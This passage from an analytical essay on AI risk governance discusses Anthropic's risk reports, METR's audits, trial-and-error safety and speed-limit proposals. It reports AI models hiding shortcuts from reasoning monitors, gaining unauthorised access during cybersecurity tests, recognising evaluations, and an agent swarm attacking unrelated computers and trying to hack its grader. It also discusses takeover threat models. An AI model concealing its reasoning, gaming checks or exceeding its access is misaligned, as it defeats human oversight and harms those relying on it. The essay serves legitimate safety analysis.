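METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. That evidence is a reasonable basis for a judgement in May, but nobody had it when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

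The next report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think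 its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The next decision depends heavily on why the risk estimate is low. If safeguards keep the risk low, a more capable model may be safe with the same safeguards. But if the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a disaster, the estimate becomes less reassuring as they improve. One of Anthropic's arguments was that its experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Robert Trager had the same worry about iterative deployment.

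Two companies could both truthfully report that they looked for a dangerous hidden fault and found nothing, even if one used a method too weak to reveal much. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each company's model has a 10 percent chance of such a fault and that neither company's review ever raises a false alarm. The first company's review misses a fault nine times in ten, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.9), or about 9 percent. The second company's review misses a fault one time in ten, so a clean result lowers the chance to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.9), or about 1 percent.

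Another difficulty with behavioural tests is that models increasingly recognise them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model may behave just as well when it does not suspect a test, but the test results alone cannot establish that.

METR's second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again concerned automated research. Published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If outside experts with extensive access cannot determine whether a model had crossed a threshold nearly four months earlier, that threshold is a poor trigger for safeguards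 that need to be ready when a model crosses it.

One remedy would be to set the trigger well below the level that causes concern and to treat an unclear result as if the model had reached the trigger. Anthropic says it has sometimes applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. This precaution is practical when the safeguard is a classifier, but much more burdensome when the company must stop developing or deploying the model.

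### A correction that removed the warning sign

Google discovered by accident that correcting a model can damage the evidence needed to judge the correction. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. Models commonly take shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic check without solving the underlying problem. During training, a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly affected the written reasoning as well as the model's answers.

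To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any product. It published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng reprints.

| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61 percent |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26 percent |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

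The problem had probably grown, although someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had removed more than half of it. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 112 to about 460.

In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This was one small run, and the signs of shortcuts are an indirect measure, but a decline is what one would expect when a developer trains a model on the same signal it uses for monitoring. OpenAI's reliance on thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 had a similar flaw. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave Google's accident as an example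 of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google's analysis is a better example of the Study step than most of the hospital projects. Google compared two runs, measured the fault in more than one way and published an unflattering result. The second measure was essential because, to know whether a correction has worked, a developer needs at least one measure that the correction cannot affect. The developer has to choose that measure before training begins.

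### What an outside auditor adds

An auditor's most basic job is to check whether a company does what it reports. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in February 2026 it counted them among the old policy's successes. The August risk report then disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to a headline in The Next Web. Revising the written policy could not have fixed this. Contractors are less worrying than anonymous members of the public, and the gap does not mean that anyone misused a model.

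Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems before the auditor has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

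METR's access has improved since then. It wrote its October review from Anthropic's internal risk report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

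Giving an auditor more access does not always make more information public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR does not sell the models.

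Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the improvement is slight. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop a release, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, because METR has published criticism that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed.

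Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. An auditor normally checks a company's claims against an agreed standard, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not state their claims about risk in a form that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. A more independent auditor would not solve these problems. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can develop standards.

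The American government is extending outside audits to more AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have some experience of outside assessment because they took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

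Under the deadlines, companies may hire their auditors a month before anyone has set the standards. The auditors can use that month to check simple facts, such as whether each safeguard covers all the conversations it should cover. They could also ask to see the evidence before a release. METR published its October review 97 days after the period it assessed, which was too late to affect the decisions it reviewed, though the review could still improve the next risk report.

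## Whether trial and error can prevent loss of control over AI

While building the first atomic bomb, physicists asked whether its heat could set the atmosphere on fire. If the explosion made nitrogen in the air fuse, and the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread around the planet. No small test could settle the question, because a bomb too weak to start the reaction would have taught them little about a stronger one, and nobody would have survived a test that started it.

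The physicists relied on a calculation instead. Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote up a version of it in August 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air loses as radiation. Where they were unsure of a value, they chose one that made a runaway reaction look more likely, assuming for instance that every reaction released as much energy as possible. They still found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at any temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could reach those temperatures.

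*The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Inside Science) reports that physicists had ruled out the disaster before the first explosion in July 1945, and that Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it. The 1946 report still called for further work at its end. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes this as a sign that the bomb's builders went ahead without a firm answer, although the report came a year after the test. He sees the same pattern in 2023, when OpenAI judged that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for more research, and released it. But the physicists understood the forces between nuclei well enough to put an upper limit on the danger, and a more thorough calculation in 1979 confirmed their conclusion. OpenAI could not do the same, because nobody has a theory of AI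 that can supply such a limit.

The equivalent fear about AI is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they depend on. Trial and error can prevent this only if releasing a very powerful AI is more like changing a hospital routine than exploding the first atomic bomb.

### Learning from each system in turn

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which Miles Brundage criticised for its account of GPT-2, argues that iterative "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" if AI improves gradually, as OpenAI now expects. A company can then study how people misuse the current system and how it goes wrong, and use the lessons to make the next one safe. Society also gets time to adapt.

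The statement is more cautious than that phrase suggests. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit it to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with releasing today's models in steps, but adds that the practice works only if a company also uses it to find out when to stop. OpenAI leaves that decision largely to its safety framework, so the doctrine can be no better than the framework's thresholds.

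*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a different reason for optimism. It argues that AI will transform society over decades, even if its methods improve suddenly, because companies still have to turn new methods into products and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their layouts. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could enlarge each trial only as far as safety allowed. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

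Slow adoption leaves time for trial and error, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to drastic measures against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can quickly restore its records after a cyberattack is safer whether a person or an AI wrote the attack. This approach gained some support in 2026, when Britain's cybersecurity agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. But resilience depends on people still being able to recover, and loss of control would take that ability away.

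Narayanan and Kapoor cite the errors in Epic's sepsis model to explain why AI spreads slowly where safety matters, but hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had properly tested it, which counts against their claim.

### The attempt that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, reject the comparison with ordinary technology. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides the development of AI into the period before AI can kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and the period after. They argue that researchers have to develop alignment methods in the first period that will work in the second, when one failure is fatal.

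An online supplement to the book, reprinted in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), compares testing an AI to testing a co-worker called Bob before making him dictator of your country. Suppose you make Bob mock dictator of your town and he behaves well. The townspeople could have thrown him out at any moment, so you have not learned what he would do with an army. An AI that sees no realistic chance of taking power during a test is in the same position. Researchers could try to make it believe that it has a chance, but they would need a sound theory of its mind to know whether they had succeeded.

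Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, he compares today's methods to a fragile mathematical function that most neural networks used for decades, until researchers adopted a much simpler one that worked better. He expects the first critical attempt at alignment to rely on similarly fragile methods. He and Soares acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt in conditions they could not test, as with some space probes, but only when they understand their work very well. They think AI researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding and should stop advancing the technology.

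MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives one author's view and not the institute's, adds that continuous progress can still be fast. OpenAI itself expects a transformation to start within a few years and to leave the world more different from today than today is from the 1500s. The essay also objects to treating uncertainty as a reason to proceed, arguing that people who want to run an experiment that might kill everyone should have to show that it won't.

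John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, observes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. This is good advice about where to add effort, but it is not evidence that those cases are likely. He also assumes that companies will run the cycle properly when it can work, which many of the hospital teams failed to do.

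### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people can learn before the critical attempt, even though nobody can repeat it. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that the attempt can't be repeated and the claim that nothing can be learned before it. Christiano points out that people can study small models of alignment failures and try to understand how AI systems work inside. He worries, however, that nothing forces companies to solve the problem, since they can build valuable products without doing so. He therefore thinks that having only one attempt makes the task much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science.

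A single attempt is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely and safer work cannot reduce the risk enough. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith gives the example of the first sip from a bottle of water. The water might contain poison, and the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The moon landing was riskier, but engineers had learned enough from safer work to succeed the first time.

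Both sides can agree that research on weaker systems is worth doing, but they disagree about how much of the risk it cannot address. Suppose, for illustration, that the critical attempt would have a 50 percent chance of failing today, and that each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk it can address. If it can address all of the risk, five years of work reduces the chance of failure to 16 percent. If 15 of the 50 percentage points come from conditions that only the real attempt creates, five years of work reduces the chance to 26 percent, and no amount of further work brings it below 15 percent.

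Surviving the first critical attempt would not end the danger either, because companies would go on to build stronger systems. Häggström considers the 2 percent risk of extinction that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept for the development of AI as a whole. If companies instead accepted that risk for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

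### Do weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave?

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an alignment researcher's critique of the book, calls the division into before and after "anti empirical" because it seems to make any evidence from today's systems irrelevant. In the discussion that followed, the critic retold the story of Bob so that he would be an intern, a manager, a mayor and a governor before anyone made him dictator. The critic's reason was that AI systems come in many generations, and people give each a little more responsibility. Researchers could see which alignment methods kept working as the models grew. The critic did not expect a method to work well one day and fail completely after one more short training run.

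Christiano similarly expects developers to keep training their systems as those systems become more capable, so no method will have to carry over from a weak system to a vastly stronger one in a single step. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends the related hope that a habit of following instructions will carry over to new situations.

Defenders of the book replied that researchers can improve their monitoring after each failure, but that only an AI capable of taking over would put the monitoring to its final test, which nobody could repeat. They added that some training methods that look good in light use go wrong when developers apply them heavily. The critic agreed that problems can get worse with scale but expected researchers to notice. MIRI's essay quotes OpenAI, which stated in 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence because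 people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

Recent evidence supports the critic on ordinary faults. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery before the April 2025 update, and the shortcuts that Google studied in 2026 were a well-known problem, so neither was a new kind of fault that appeared without warning in a stronger model. The evidence is much weaker on how an AI behaves once it could win, which is the question Yudkowsky and Soares care about. In October 2026, METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of what the models could not do. Good behaviour in a test is also less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested.

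A more demanding check would borrow the prediction step from the PDSA cycle. Before training a new model, a developer would use only data from earlier generations to predict how often the model would deceive its users or disable a monitor. It would publish the prediction and then have outsiders measure the results. A run of accurate predictions would be good evidence that weaker systems are informative about stronger ones, especially if some of the new models had options that the old ones lacked. The run would have to cover many generations to be convincing, because a method that failed at 45 percent of the jumps between generations would still have a 5 percent chance of getting five in a row right. Even a perfect record could not include the jump to a system able to take over.

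### Will people see the failures in time?

The critic's second argument is that an AI with dangerous aims would make mistakes. Systems that still fail at many other tasks are unlikely to hide their intentions perfectly, so people would see a series of increasingly large failures. If the outcome were still bad, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all". Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy that depends on such failures being visible. A developer sets up safeguards that are likely to catch a misaligned model and then corrects the model, rather than trying to build an aligned one at the first attempt.

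Wentworth gives three reasons why failures might stay hidden, and illustrates the first with a software manager who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages. The programmers fix some errors but stop the program from reporting others. Wentworth fears the same result when developers train AI on people's ratings, because the training rewards any fault that the raters overlook.

His second reason is that people may not know what to look for. Someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, and finds that it works, may never think to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. His third reason is that harm can take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people appeared only after decades of widespread use, and no laboratory trial of the engine would have revealed them.

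The first problem can grow while a developer makes real progress. Suppose a model has 80 visible faults and 20 hidden ones. In each round of training, the developer removes half of the visible faults and accidentally hides another tenth of them. After three rounds, about 5 visible faults and 32 hidden ones remain. The total has fallen from 100 to about 38, but the number of hidden faults has risen by more than 60 percent. The developer, who sees only that visible faults have fallen by 94 percent, would probably feel ready to give the model much more responsibility.

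Events in 2025 and 2026 do not support the extreme version of either view. There were many failures, and users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within a weekend. But Google's penalty for shortcuts made the shortcuts harder to detect, as Wentworth would have predicted. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models also missed one, which staff found only while preparing material for METR. These failures were all detectable, but finding every one took some luck.

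Developers could measure how well they detect faults in their models by planting some. One team would secretly train a model to pursue a hidden aim, and another would look for it using only the company's normal monitoring. If the second team caught nearly all such models, including ones that had learned to hide from monitoring, the critic's case would be much stronger. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a high detection rate would be less conclusive than a low one.

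Trial and error also depends on people knowing how to fix the failures they see. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of *Titan*, a tourist submersible that imploded on a dive to the *Titanic* in 2023, killing all five people aboard. They argue that warning signs are useless to people who do not know what to do about them, and that AI companies have not reacted meaningfully to the signs they already have. The second claim is too broad, since OpenAI changed its release rules after the flattering update and Google stopped penalising what its models write in their reasoning. But those faults had known remedies, whereas a company that discovered its best model was deceiving it might have no remedy except to stop using the model.

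### Will power shift suddenly or gradually?

A critical attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense requires AI systems that could take over if they tried. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways this could become possible.

| What could defeat humanity | How to prevent it | Difficulty, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system | Possible, and worth working towards |
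| Several AIs acting together | Rely less on AIs to guard other AIs, and stop them from coordinating | Harder |
| Several AIs seeking power separately within a short time | Avoid situations that would prompt many of them to act at once | Harder still |
| Several AIs seeking power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each case before the next | Easier than over a short time |

The table shows why spreading power among many AI systems only partly protects against loss of control. If no person can follow a superintelligent hacker's actions, the defence may have to rely on other superintelligent systems. This prevents any one system from taking power alone, but people then depend on the defending systems not joining the attempt. A war or natural disaster could also give many systems a reason to seek power at the same time, even if they had never communicated.

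Many critics of the book expect AI systems to gradually take over more of the economy, with no single release being decisive. Christiano thinks that before any AI could easily overpower humanity, earlier ones will have either caused a less dramatic disaster or greatly advanced research, including on alignment. But he also thinks the final step could be an abrupt coup, and that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years or even months. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now puts the chance of a slow transition at only 40 percent. By his definition, a transition is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

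The speed of AI progress matters because people need time to complete each cycle of trial and error. The critic in the *Non-review* discussion reads METR's data as showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. METR published its October 2026 review of Anthropic's models 97 days after the period it covered. At that rate, the newest models could by then complete tasks about 45 percent longer than the reviewed models could. If task length quadrupled every three months instead, they could complete tasks more than four times as long. Progress would be equally continuous in both cases, but the review would be far less useful in the second.

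Mythos Preview's jump in cyberattack skills was large enough to upset a company's plans but too small to give one system an unbeatable lead, since Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up within a year. This favours the gradual view. The best reason to doubt that progress will stay gradual is that AI may start to accelerate its own development. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and factories would do little to slow this acceleration, because AI development takes place inside a few companies.

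Outsiders could follow this better if companies regularly disclosed how far their best internal model was ahead of their best public one, and how much AI was speeding up their research. A lead that stayed at a few months would support the gradualists, while a growing lead would suggest that the public was no longer learning from the most capable systems.

### Can fixing small failures lead to a larger one?

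The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work itself may be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who will certainly fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would fall further. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps.

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
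2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, though they think other definitions would also work. They exclude measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous later.

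Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that it requires precision, which destruction does not. If AI strengthens both attack and defence, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for disaster. Others hope to reduce the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary precautions can help, but doubt that they would be enough against a very powerful AI. A third group argues that people may learn from the first failure, or that AI may do enough good to outweigh the harm.

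An invented example helps distinguish these replies. AI passes through three levels of power, at which a failure does 1, 10 and 1,000 units of damage respectively. The chance of failure at each of the first two levels is 50 percent without safety measures and 10 percent with them. The table gives the expected damage under different assumptions about the third level and about what people do after a failure.

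| Assumption | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at the third level is certain, and development ends after the first failure | 253 | 811 |
| The measures also cut the risk at the third level from 50 to 10 percent, and development ends after the first failure | 128 | 82 |
| The measures do nothing at the third level, where the risk is 50 percent, and development ends after the first failure | 128 | 406 |
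| The measures do nothing at the third level, and development continues after each failure | 506 | 501 |

The first row reproduces the philosophers' conclusion. The second shows that imperfect safety measures can be worthwhile, as long as they also work on powerful systems. In the third, the argument succeeds even though failure is not certain, because the measures prevent the early failures that would have ended development and leave the largest risk unchanged.

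The fourth row exposes a weakness, because a small failure protects people from a larger one only if they respond by stopping or by solving the underlying problem. If they carry on as before, withholding safety measures only adds damage. Cappelen and colleagues themselves call it naive to expect even a severe failure to end all further development. If people won't stop after a severe failure, they are even less likely to stop after a mild one, which leaves little reason to let mild failures happen.

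The third premise is still realistic. Anthropic released a model of the Mythos class to the public in June 2026 because it believed its new classifiers made the release safe, so a safety measure led to wider use of a more powerful system. A developer can avoid the situation in the third row by asking whether each repair would work on a much stronger model. If it would not, the developer should record the fault as unsolved and not treat its disappearance as a reason to proceed.

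### Many reversible steps

People could also lose control without a takeover or any single disaster. Mowshowitz describes how competition could lead to "gradual disempowerment" even if developers solved alignment. A company that keeps a person in charge of every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide more quickly and cheaply. Each company, court or ministry has a good reason of its own to let AI decide a little more, and together these choices leave people with less and less influence.

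Wentworth quotes an earlier version of this argument by Christiano, who called it "going out with a whimper". Trial and error is very good at improving things people can measure quickly, such as profits or reported crime, but worse at improving what those figures stand for. Police could lower reported crime by discouraging complaints, and a company could raise profits by manipulating its customers. People can correct such distortions for a while, but as the systems become more complex, people need AI to tell them whether things are going well. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

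Suppose a government agency does 100 jobs and gives one to AI each month. It keeps enough trained staff to take back any one job within a month, so each step is reversible. After five years, AI does 60 of the jobs. If a fault then appears in the model behind all of them, the agency needs five years to take them back at one job a month. A series of reversible steps has left the agency unable to reverse them all quickly enough to matter.

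Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can adapt over such a long period. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Carlsmith also thinks a longer period gives people more chances to notice and correct a problem. This reply is good where someone is responsible for the combined effect of all the steps, but weaker where each organisation watches only its own step, as with the hospitals whose separate alert systems could together confuse a doctor who moved between them.

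Evidence of gradual disempowerment is still limited to small examples. Four American health systems could not turn off their sepsis alerts for a study because patient care already depended on them. In conversations with Claude, cases where users might be handing over their judgement became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Both examples show how people can come to depend on a tool before deciding whether they should, but neither shows that society is losing control. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 is only mildly reassuring, because the public had been using the model for just three days.

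Small tests could check whether an agency can still go back to working without AI. An agency could turn off its AI for one job for a week each year and record how long people took to restore the service and how many mistakes they made. If the figures got worse from year to year, the agency would know that its steps were becoming harder to reverse, and it could stop handing jobs to AI until it had trained more staff. These drills would not show what would happen if every agency had to go back at once, so a government would also need to run them with several agencies together.

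## Speed limits and waiting periods

Trial and error stops working if each new AI system arrives before anyone has finished studying the last one. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits on how fast or how far companies should take AI. Two economists had already worked out what an ideal speed limit would look like in a simplified model. Their work helps distinguish a useful delay from one that only postpones the same risk.

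### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that two developments had persuaded him that companies must slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

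He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and general pacing of the most advanced models. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

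*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal for a speed limit in the form of a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)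 reprints the explanation that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI, which had paused training in September, published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education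 researcher, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026).

Downes has a point, since an evolving limit could be loosened whenever it became inconvenient. But OpenAI's design would keep a company below the threshold until its safeguards are ready, which is an advantage over a fixed 14-day wait that ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. For the threshold to be meaningful, the companies would have to agree on how to measure a model's capability and who judges the safeguards.

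### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. Companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes loss as one measure among others. He quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than counting computing power alone, because companies are learning to get more from the same computers.

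Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures he used to show how much this matters.

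| Pair of OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training models, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

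These objections are strong if loss is the only measure, but Pachocki had proposed using others too. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would close the gap that o3 exposes, but a company can measure a model's final abilities only after training it. A forecast based on loss could warn the company earlier, and the full set of measures could determine what it may do with the finished model.

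### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

How much people learn about a technology during a delay depends on how they learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes between learning by doing, which means finding out by using more of the technology, and learning by waiting, which means finding out as time passes while use stays at its present scale.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a society that gradually learns, by waiting, whether a new technology will cause a disaster. In the model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Firms adopt it too quickly if they do not bear all the damage. Faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more productive technology may also do more damage when people misuse it.

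Joshua Gans comes close to the opposite conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He considers regulators who learn about harms from real-world use. They learn little by waiting and discover problems sooner when adoption is faster. The argument for speed is stronger if regulators can reverse adoption, much as the regulator in the two-period example did best by starting at full scale when it could cut back at will.

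Whether release or delay teaches more can depend on the danger. OpenAI learned how flattering its April 2025 update was by releasing it, and running the same tests for longer would not have revealed this. In contrast, researchers can study how to detect deception in today's models without releasing a stronger one. Other harms, such as dependence on chatbots, become visible only after many people have used them for a long time, which Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also allows for.

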